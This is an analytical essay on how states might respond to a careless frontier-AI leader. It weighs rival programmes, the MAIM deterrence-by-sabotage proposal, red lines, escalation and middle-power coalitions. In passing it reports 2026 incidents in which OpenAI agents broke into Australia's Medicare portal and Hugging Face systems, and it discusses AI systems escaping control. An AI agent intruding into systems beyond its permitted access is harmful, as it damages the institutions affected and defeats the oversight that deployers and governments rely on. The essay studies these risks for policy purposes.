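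The sum is also too high if the two programmes are likely to fail together. Laboratories use similar methods, so one undiscovered flaw could ruin both programmes. If they always succeeded or failed together, the risk would stay at 5 percent. China might not train its own system. Wildeford and Delaney wrote in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (2025) that it could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. The copy would have the original's flaws, and perhaps fewer safeguards.

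The sum is too low in another respect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a catastrophe could happen at several stages of development, including long after the first general AI. If each of three generations of systems carried a 5 percent risk, one programme would carry a total risk of about 14 percent, and two programmes about 26 percent.

Whether a second programme is worth its risk depends on how much its builders fear domination by the leader. Suppose a foreign country would lose 1,000 units in a catastrophe and 300 if the leader dominated it. Suppose also that the leader's programme has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and, if it succeeds, a 40 percent chance of leading to domination. Without a programme, the country's expected loss is 164, of which 50 comes from catastrophe and 114 from domination. A second programme that ruled out domination and provoked no haste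 would cut the expected loss to 97.5, but if both sides hurried, it would rise to 190. If the leader were friendly and had only a 1 percent chance of turning on the country, the expected loss without a programme would be about 53, so the country would be better off not building one.

### What a careful second programme could gain

The case for building anyway is that a country with capable AI of its own depends less on the leader and has more say in the rules. Its experts have trained and tested such systems, so the leader cannot easily dismiss their views on safety. If the second programme is careful and carries a risk of 1 percent, the leader's risk only has to fall from 5 percent to about 4 to bring the total back to where it was. The second country might achieve that by setting a good example or making a well-informed complaint.

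Britain's nuclear programme is a partly encouraging precedent for building a rival programme. British scientists had helped build the first atomic bombs, but in 1946 the US Congress cut off almost all cooperation. Britain carried on alone and tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and in 1958 the United States agreed to share weapons information again. But to get material for that bomb quickly, officials had pushed the reactors at Windscale, in north-west England, beyond what their designers intended. In October 1957 one caught fire and spread radioactive material over England and parts of Europe. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, who was seeking the agreement with Washington at the time, kept the full inquiry report secret.

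A second AI programme would face the same pressure to move quickly, because it gains influence by staying close to the frontier. A government that mainly wants expertise can get much of it by testing other people's models, as Britain's AI Security Institute does, without creating another source of accidents.

Keeping up might also make war less likely. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, an analyst at the American research organisation RAND, argues that the United States should keep investing so that it never falls far enough behind to do something desperate. He was advising Washington, but the same reasoning applies to China. Delaney likewise notes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that China may not feel a need to attack American AI if it expects to follow closely behind.

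However, the challenger could itself become a target. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude that war over the technology is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly than to prevent one. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, when China was trying to catch up.

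### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that governments deter one another from rushing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

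Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out all the research that produces their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. They think this could give one state complete dominance, and that losing control would be "highly likely and the default" if the process ran at full speed.

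Deterrence would then work because a rival that foresaw the response would not start a recursion. The state's spies would learn of the preparations, and the state would make its alarm known. If the rival continued, the state would interfere with the project covertly, and if that failed, it would escalate step by step towards open attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues think superpowers are already in this position, because the largest AI projects are hard to hide and hard to defend. They want governments to keep it that way by agreeing not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Governments would also build data centres far from cities and let inspectors check which ones were only running ordinary services.

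The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a simple formula for the nuclear case. A first strike pays only if the prize is larger than

(*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) / π

where π is the chance of disarming the enemy, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the cost of striking. If *I* is negligible and *D* is 1,000, the prize has to exceed 1,000 when π is one half, and 9,000 when π is one tenth. Retaliation is what keeps both sides still. But in the paper's model nobody can retaliate against a state that controls superintelligence, and if that state loses control, its rival is ruined too.

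*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that an escaped system is unlikely to weigh threats as a government does. Any threat therefore has to influence the people building the system before it escapes. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this and compare their scheme with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme in advance.

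### Fear of domination and fear of an accident

Hendrycks and colleagues give two reasons why a state might sabotage a rival's project. The rival could keep control of a superintelligence and use it to dominate everyone else, or it could lose control and endanger everyone, including itself. In their argument both reasons lead to the same attack, so they don't need to ask which one motivates it. If the leader is careless but not hostile, only the second reason, loss of control, applies.

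Fear of accidental harm from another country has moved a government to use force at least once. In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered oil tanker, ran aground off Cornwall, and the British bombed the wreck to burn off its oil. Nobody thought Liberia meant any harm. The case led to a 1969 convention that lets coastal states act against foreign ships on the high seas when an accident threatens them with serious oil pollution. It is a limited precedent for attacking a leading state's AI programme, because Liberia was not going to fight for an abandoned wreck.

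The best-known preventive attacks on nuclear sites, such as Israel's on Iraq in 1981 and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in 2025, aimed to stop those countries from building nuclear weapons. No government seems to have bombed a foreign reactor because it feared a meltdown. This is weaker evidence than it looks that states would not attack a reckless AI programme. Bombing a working reactor could cause the disaster the attackers feared, while bombing a data centre would not release anything comparable.

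When the leader has nuclear weapons, the risk of war that a rival would accept by attacking depends heavily on its motive. Suppose an attack has an even chance of stopping the leader's programme for good, and the attacker would lose 500 in a nuclear war. On the earlier figures, a country worried only about an accident expects to lose 50 if it does nothing, so an attack saves it 25 on average. It should attack only if the chance of nuclear war is below 5 percent. A country that also fears domination expects to lose 164, so it could accept a chance of up to about 16 percent, more than three times as high.

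The calculation also assumes that the government believes the 5 percent figure. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers without experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which makes them complacent about rogue AI but also less inclined to go to war over it. They add that fear of a rival's decisive advantage might still make a nuclear power risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis; no comparable crisis has arisen over an accident.

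Some writers argue that the risk of an accident is enough to justify force. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty on similar lines. It allows limited military action as a last resort, after diplomacy has failed, and only until the threat is gone. It is meant to restrain not only aggressive governments but also those that wrongly believe a "recklessly created" superintelligence would benefit them. But the draft assumes that world leaders will have come to understand the danger, in which case a leading state would have its own reasons to stop.

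Outsiders could tell the two motives apart by what the threatening state does with its own programme. If it fears an accident, it should be willing to stop its own risky research too. If China disrupted American AI while racing ahead itself, Delaney expects the United States would escalate, and Americans could reasonably doubt that safety was the reason.

### Finding the line

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis tests the scheme against seven conditions for deterrence. Three are about the red line, the act that triggers a response. A rival must be unable to reach superintelligence without crossing it, others must be able to see when it is crossed, and everyone must understand where it is. The other four are that the threatening state has the means to act, that it has the will to act, that the penalty outweighs the prize, and that the rival responds to consequences at all.

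The line that would trigger an attack is the weakest part of the scheme. AI takes over research gradually, so a state can approach a recursion in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. AI abilities also improve together, so a company that only wants a better programming assistant may bring a recursion closer. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and its abilities may grow after training. Foreign spies have to judge all this with less access than the developers have. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than the scheme's inventors acknowledge.

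Inspections would help, but MIRI argues that the plan for getting them is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to win states the right to inspect, but that threat is not very persuasive when it is tied to a line that states cannot see without inspections.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence works with vague red lines. American officials have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. Judges apply words like "reasonable" every day. States could also talk to each other as the technology develops, and an early, mild act of interference would show a rival that it had gone too far. They think a recursion would take months at least, which leaves time for such talks and warnings.

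The reply is convincing about aggressors, since a government planning to dominate others knows roughly what they will object to and can decide how close to come to it. It is less convincing about timing. Gradual progress gives rivals time to react but no obvious moment to do so, while sudden progress gives them an obvious moment that may come too late. Mazarr expects "a thousand incremental steps", spread unevenly across fields, and thinks this makes sudden domination unlikely. But it doesn't make an accident unlikely, since any of those steps could be taken carelessly.

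### Delay and escalation

Even an attack on the right target at the right time might not achieve much. MIRI argues that sabotage would usually only delay a project, because developers can go back to an earlier saved version and spread their work over other sites. Abecassis describes war games in which players acting for the United States and China sabotaged each other, and AI development slowed but never stopped, though he admits that the sample is small. Mazarr, citing a critique he wrote with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

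Delaying the leader helps some attackers more than others. A state that fears domination can use the time to catch up, but one that fears an accident gains only if somebody uses the time to make AI safer. A company repairing sabotaged systems with a rival close behind may instead make its AI less safe.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the scheme need not stop every project to be useful. A state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting itself, which would slow it down. It would also have a reason to choose safer methods if other states reserved their strongest threats for the most dangerous ones. A rival that ignored all warnings would at least reveal its intentions. But such defiance might show only that the rival's leaders think the fears are silly, not that they are hostile.

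Escalation is the gravest worry. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a damaging enough cyberattack, so Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Their threat to attack the American programme would then not be credible. If they did attack, two nuclear powers would be in direct conflict over evidence that neither could fully trust. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr predicted "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that Cold War stability came from each side's ability to survive a first strike, whereas Mutual Assured AI Malfunction makes striking first the normal way of keeping order.

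Hendrycks and Khoja say that many of these complaints are really about superintelligence races. They argue that poor intelligence about rivals and sudden breakthroughs would tempt governments to attack with or without their proposal, and that agreed steps of escalation would at least slow the process down. They are right about the temptation. But armed forces also use doctrine to decide what to prepare for, and a state that expects attacks on its laboratories will prepare to retaliate.

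Delaney reviewed the whole debate in December 2025 and estimated a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gave a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would set American AI back by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then give way rather than risk a world war. Together these imply about a 25 percent chance that all three would happen. The estimates are one analyst's guesses, but the result is well short of the certainty implied by the name "mutual assured AI malfunction".

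Other proposals try to remove the motive for attacking. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explores how the United States could persuade adversaries that it would not trample them if it gained a decisive advantage through AI. Such reassurance could make war less likely, but it does nothing about an AI system that escapes the control of a well-intentioned government. Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, put more weight on resilience, a country's ability to absorb shocks and carry on.

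Resilience is the best form of internal balancing against a careless leader. Protecting a hospital's computers makes it safer from both foreign attacks and escaped AI agents without frightening anyone, which is the easy case in Jervis's terms. Such protection would probably have been enough against the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, but it might be far from enough against a superintelligence.

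### Threatening a careless leader

A careless leader poses a special problem for deterrence because it may not know that it is near a red line. OpenAI's staff misread the warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion, and officials in Washington presumably knew less. Researchers disagree about where the line should be, and those interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided on whether red lines would work at all. One said that "the more concrete your red line", the further it is from the danger it is supposed to mark.

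Threatening to attack the leader's programme can still work, because the leader can fear an attack without recognising that its own programme is dangerous. As with the loss of foreign markets, though, rivals would have to be more likely to act against a hurried programme than a careful one. If they could not tell the two apart, the threat would give the leader no reason to be careful, and it might hurry more to finish before an attack.

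Covert sabotage is a particularly poor way to teach a company to be careful. Hendrycks and Khoja say their scheme does not depend on anyone knowing who carried out an attack, and that may be true when the leader already expects one. But when a training run fails for no apparent reason, a careless company is likely to blame a software bug and try again. To change its habits, it would have to know that the failure was a penalty and what the penalty was for.

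A threatened leader would also have good reason to hide its work. Secrecy would shut out foreign spies, but also the testers and journalists who might notice a mistake.

MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the number of them in one place. Even a government that understands nothing about its companies' models can count chips, so a careless leader could not cross the line without noticing. But the rule would deny everyone some of AI's benefits and would stop careful laboratories as well as careless ones.

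Very few governments could make such threats. American allies have the least reason to fear conquest by Washington, so if they feared its AI, they would be the clearest case of fearing only an accident. But it is hard to imagine Australia or Germany threatening to bomb a data centre in Texas. That leaves China and perhaps Russia, which has a weak AI industry and, in Delaney's view, may have more reason than China to attack. Washington would probably treat a threat from either as hostile, even if it were motivated only by concern about safety.

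## Siding with the leader, leaving it to others, or doubting the danger

Most of the countries that an American AI accident could harm have neither threatened the United States nor done much else about the risk. Only 20 of the 193 members of the United Nations backed the Call for Control when it appeared. Even a government that understands the danger can sensibly keep quiet, because it may have a lot to gain from the leader and little chance of changing the leader's behaviour on its own.

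### What the leader can offer

Schweller thinks Walt found so little bandwagoning because Walt looked only at states facing a serious threat and asked whether they resisted or gave in. States that join the stronger side for gain need not feel threatened, so Walt's cases left them out. Italy, for example, declared war on France in 1940, when the French were already losing, and Schweller does not think fear of Germany was the main reason.

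Walt recognised another motive, appeasing a dangerous state in the hope that it will attack somebody else. This makes little sense when the danger is carelessness. An escaped AI system would not spare loyal allies, and it might hurt them more because they run more American software. Governments that side with a careless leader probably want its models, chips or military protection.

In June 2026, foreign governments learned how quickly they can lose access to American models. According to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), Anthropic had just offered Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government told the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. The US government also appeared to push OpenAI into restricting its newest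 model, but it later lifted the restrictions on both companies. A foreign government could conclude from this that it should depend less on Washington, or that it should be careful not to annoy Washington.

Kazakhstan has tried to profit from both superpowers. Fortune's *Everyone is hedging* (2026) reports that the country's AI minister went to Washington in June to join Pax Silica, an American-led group that works on AI supply chains. Three weeks later he was in Shanghai, where Kazakhstan became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Kazakhstan also signed the Call for Control, which shows that a government can profit from both and still ask for safety tests. Working with both may get harder, because the State Department says countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica while they take a substantial part in initiatives with a competing vision.

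A country could instead commit itself to one superpower. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* lists this as one of four approaches, in which a state adopts one superpower's technology in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. After June, it seems optimistic to call these benefits guaranteed. The 2025 proposal *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* calls the extreme version a "Vassal's Wager", in which a country allies itself with a superpower and hopes that its sovereignty will survive once that superpower has a decisive advantage. The country also has to hope that the superpower never loses control of its AI, and can do very little to prevent that.

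Bandwagoning for profit depends on the leader offering something scarce. If free Chinese models were nearly as good as American ones, losing access to the American ones would hardly matter. Winter-Levy and colleagues call the gap between the best systems and the cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". They expect Washington to restrict access most aggressively when the premium is large and progress is fast, which is also when an accident would probably be most dangerous. Governments that depend on American models would then have the most reason to object to reckless development, but they would also lose the most if Washington cut off their access in response.

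Other states may side with a state because it has become too strong to defeat, as Fiammenghi argues in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (2011). If AI made the United States that strong, they could resist it less even as the risk of an accident kept growing.

### Ten exposed states

A state may pass the buck, leaving others to resist the leader, even if the leader offers it no reward. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, explain that it may want to avoid the burden of resisting, or may expect to end up stronger if the others exhaust one another. In 1936, after German troops entered the Rhineland, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's occasion to take the lead. Some leaders in both countries also hoped that Germany and Russia would fight each other to a standstill. Only the first reason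 applies to an AI catastrophe, which would leave nobody stronger. When less is at stake, though, a country that stays quiet might win a data centre that its neighbour loses by complaining.

Christensen and Snyder expect buck-passing when there are several great powers and governments believe defence is easier than attack. Those governments think their partners can hold out for a while, so waiting seems safe. Before 1914 leaders believed the opposite and tied themselves to reckless allies because they could not risk their defeat. A government that trusts ordinary computer security to contain an escaped AI system likewise feels it can wait for others to complain first. The incidents of 2026 probably encourage that trust, since OpenAI's agents did little lasting damage in Australia.

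Free-riding is a problem even among states that agree about the danger. In the earlier worked example, the leader's haste added four percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would cause the rest of the world a loss of 10,000. Suppose that ten equally exposed states share that loss, so the added risk is an expected loss of 40 for each. Each state that pressures the leader reduces the risk by 0.4 percentage points, which is worth 4 to each of the ten. A state that applies pressure loses 12 through reduced trade and American retaliation.

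| Other states applying pressure | Result for a state that joins them | Result for a state that stays quiet |
|---|---|---|
| None | −8 | 0 |
| Five | 12 | 20 |
| Nine | 28 | 36 |

If all ten act, each is 28 better off than if none does. But each state is 8 better off staying quiet, whatever the others do. So nobody acts, and all ten live with a risk that each would gladly give up 12 to remove.

The leader might slow down only once enough states act against it, rather than a little more with each one. Hurrying was worth only 5 more to it than slowing down, so if each state could lower its payoff from hurrying by 1 by closing a market, and it was certain to be caught, six states would be enough and five would not. A state would lose 12 by joining and gain 40 if it turned out to be the sixth, so it should join if it sees at least a 30 percent chance that exactly five others will. This is much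 more hopeful than the case where the leader responds gradually, because six states that trust one another can act and none of them gains by dropping out. They could build that trust with an agreement that binds nobody until six have signed.

Real states are also unequal. A state with five times the stake would gain 20 from its own pressure and should act even if no other state joins it. This fits the economist Mancur Olson's argument that the largest member of a group often provides a shared benefit while smaller members ride free. The European Union is the obvious candidate for this role, since it has a large market and already has an AI law. Smaller governments may be happy to leave the EU to press the United States.

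Rewards make a coalition harder to form. If the leader gave access worth 30 to each state that stayed quiet, all ten would be better off taking the reward and living with the danger than acting together for a gain of 28. The leader may be able to provide access to a model, and so prevent a coalition, at very little expense.

### Divided and unconvinced governments

Domestic politics can also keep a government from acting. Schweller's later book *Unanswered Threats* (2006) uses it to explain underbalancing, in which states respond to a threat too weakly or too late. Leaders may disagree about whether there is a threat, society may be too divided to share the burden, or the government may fear that the effort will bring it down.

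In an older version of this argument, recounted in Schweller's 1994 article, Robert Kaufman held that Germany's aims were plain but that democratic politics delayed and diluted the response to Hitler. Walt replied that Hitler's intentions were ambiguous until the Munich agreement of 1938, and that the democracies responded vigorously after German troops occupied Prague in March 1939. Walt's reply is the stronger argument, but it is not reassuring about AI. Stangler (2012), in a review of *Unanswered Threats*, observes that disruptive states are usually easy to recognise in hindsight from their military build-ups and aggressive posturing. But a careless leader may never do anything as clear as occupying Prague before the accident itself, because a laboratory can skip a test without giving either of those signs.

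AI also divides governments internally, because the same foreign companies bring both the danger and the investment. A ministry of industry wants their data centres, while a security agency wants to inspect their AI agents. Weak governments also have another reason to side with the leader. Deborah Larson, whom Schweller also discusses, argued that a shaky regime can gain economic help and prestige by associating with a great power. *Revisiting the Bandwagoning Hypothesis* (Carter 2022), a statistical study of small states, also links domestic strife to bandwagoning.

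A government that thinks the risk is near zero has no reason to balance against the leader. In the ten-state example, each state's share of the benefit covers its cost of 12 only if the leader's haste adds at least 1.2 points to the risk. A government that estimated the increase at half a point would refuse to join even if the other nine had already signed, and no treaty design would change its mind.

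Leicht complains in *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* that middle powers lack both a plan and the motivation to make one. The leading state has a motive to keep it that way. In September 2026, according to Reuters, President Trump compared critics of AI to "very negative forces" who raise scenarios that will not happen. A government that gets its chips and most of its knowledge of frontier models from America may find it convenient to believe this.

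A government that doubts the danger and one that leaves it to others may both do nothing in public, but their preparations at home should differ. A government that takes the danger seriously still has reason to keep paper backups in its hospitals and rehearse for an attack by AI agents, because nobody else will do that for it. One that makes no such preparations is probably not worried. Many governments may be in between, believing in break-ins like the one at the Medicare portal but not in a worldwide catastrophe. They would then ask for incident reports but see no need for a pause, which is roughly the position the Call for Control took.

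### What middle powers could do together

Middle powers are countries such as Japan, Germany and Canada, which have significant industry and diplomatic influence but no frontier AI. In *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and Why This Has Become a Global Necessity*, Emerson (2026) notes that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers in January to work together against the disintegration of the world order.

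Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes "modular sovereignty", in which a group of countries pools whatever needs scale, such as large training runs, computing centres and testing, while each keeps control of how it uses the results. Japan, South Korea and Europe would go first, mainly with AI for factories, hospitals and power grids, where buyers care who controls the system. Japan would bring Noetra, a project to build AI models for robots, whose investors include 44 companies and organisations. South Korea makes many of the world's advanced memory chips.

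The plan relies on orders more than subsidies. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, and the participating governments would promise the group's suppliers a fixed share of their purchases in some categories. Brookings compares this with the early orders that helped launch Airbus. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, is a warning example because it produced years of standards work but no competitor to the American companies.

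Europe, Japan and South Korea also make equipment and materials that American chip production depends on. Brookings argues that they should not use this dependence as leverage, because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It still expects Washington to retaliate against the plan, for instance by attaching conditions to advanced chips. Winter-Levy and colleagues favor leverage more, and think a position at a chokepoint in the supply chain is valuable in almost every future they consider.

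The two disagree less than it seems, since both mainly aim to keep middle powers supplied with good AI. That would not make an American laboratory more careful. But a country with its own models and spare chips could complain about a dangerous test without fearing that its hospitals would lose AI service in response, so independence might lower the cost of 12 in the ten-state example.

The 2025 proposal to prevent superintelligence targets the leading state's conduct. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and importing their AI services. Anyone who pursued dangerous research outside an agreed verification system would face targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. By contrast, *An International Agreement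 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would begin with the United States and China as the only members of its governing council and later admit other countries with leverage.

The middle-power agreement would take effect once its members had 20 percent of the world's economy and 20 percent of its population. This applies the sixth-signature idea on a larger scale and spares early members from provoking Washington alone. The population condition is harder to meet than the economic one. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia produce well over a fifth of world output but have under a tenth of the world's people. They would need India, or several countries the size of Indonesia and Nigeria, whose governments have more immediate worries than superintelligence.

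The proposal also concedes that it could fail if a superpower thinks superintelligence is within reach, because that state may accept even complete economic isolation for a while. In the worked example, a penalty of just over 5 was enough to slow down a leader that valued the prize at 100, but it would not slow down one that valued the prize at 10,000.

### Whether dependence is too deep

Some doubt that middle powers have any such influence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The race worth winning* argues that they "do not control whether and how AI gets built" and should concentrate on adapting to it. Chatham House considers dependence on American and Chinese technology unavoidable. Even Noetra's planned computing cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so Washington could threaten the project that Brookings wants to build on.

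Catching up would be very expensive. In an interview on middle powers, Leicht estimated that a group of allied democracies would need roughly $500 billion over four years to build their own frontier models. Brookings reports that five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026, while the EU's tender for large AI computing centres offers up to €10 billion of public money. EU member states still disagree about who will host the computers and whose company will lead.

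Unity is also scarce outside Europe. The German Marshall Fund's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment* notes that middle powers have no common ideology and that their interests often differ and sometimes conflict. Washington can exploit this by dealing with them one at a time, which gives it more leverage than negotiating with a bloc, as Les Rencontres Économiques' *Power in the Twenty-First Century* notes. A tariff threat against Canada doesn't hurt the other middle powers, so each of them has a reason to stay quiet.

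The sceptics make a persuasive case against building rival models, which would also add another source of accidents, but their case against safety rules is weaker. It takes far less leverage to make a company report its incidents than to make its government give up superintelligence, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already said they would welcome a reporting law in Australia. A coalition that asked for tests and inspectors might succeed, whereas one that demanded a halt would break up as soon as it faced tariffs.

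### China's position

China depends on American AI less than other countries do and has more reason to fear it. It could oppose the American programme, race against it or call for cooperation, and in 2026 it has done some of all three.

China's official line is cooperation. A 2025 Chinese action plan called for countries to work together on developing and regulating AI, as NIPP (2026), an American defence research institute, notes. In September, after Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for a slowdown, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance. Part of the annoyance, as Chen (2026) explains in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, was that Amodei wanted democracies to slow down only as far as they could without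 losing their lead over China. Xin Qiang, a Fudan University scholar, objected that AI governance should not become a way to lock in existing advantages.

This is a fair objection. A slowdown on Amodei's terms would make an American accident less likely but leave China just as exposed to American domination. But China has not put safety first either. It was absent from the Call for Control. The World AI Cooperation Organization gives its 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan, a voice in setting standards. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the Associated Press that Beijing is courting such countries to build an alternative coalition. That is closer to soft balancing than anything America's allies have done.

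Chinese companies are competing too, though perhaps for a different goal. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes their different directions to industry constraints and Beijing's priorities. China's current five-year plan emphasises robots, and the country installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* finds evidence that Americans have misread China's aims, although the Chinese government said in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. American officials and companies accuse Chinese developers of copying abilities from American models on a large scale, which Beijing denies.

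China's requests suggest that it worries more about domination than about accidents. In public it mostly asks for chips, a share of the benefits and a say in the rules. It has complained much less about the safety of American laboratories, even after the summer's break-ins gave it plenty to criticize. One exception is the emergency channel for AI incidents that the two governments set up alongside their formal dialogue, since it would be useful mainly in an accident. Walt's original theory could explain most of China's other requests, since China would want to offset a powerful rival however carefully that rival ran its tests.

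### What could move a passive state

The Medicare break-in shows that a visible harm can prompt a government to act quickly. Within seven weeks of disclosing it, Australia had plans for a regulator, penalties and mandatory reports. But the break-in mostly prompted action in the country that suffered it, and a harm large enough to make every country act might be the catastrophe that action was meant to prevent.

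A trusted assessment of the risk could work earlier. It would have to come from people who don't sell AI or fear the competition, since foreign ministries can discount a warning from Anthropic as marketing and one from Beijing as politics. In the ten-state example, it would matter most to a government that put the added risk at about 1 point, just below the 1.2 at which joining becomes worthwhile. A government that dismissed the danger as science fiction would need much more persuading.

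Joining could also become easier, as it did with efforts to protect the ozone layer. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. In 1987, before the evidence about the cause was conclusive, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the suspected chemicals. The treaty took effect only after at least eleven countries accounting for two-thirds of consumption had ratified it, so no country had to act alone. It also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which discouraged free-riding. A later fund helped poorer countries pay for the change.

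An AI agreement could copy each of these terms, but it would be harder to reproduce the position of the United States, which was one of the largest producers of the chemicals and also pressed for the treaty.
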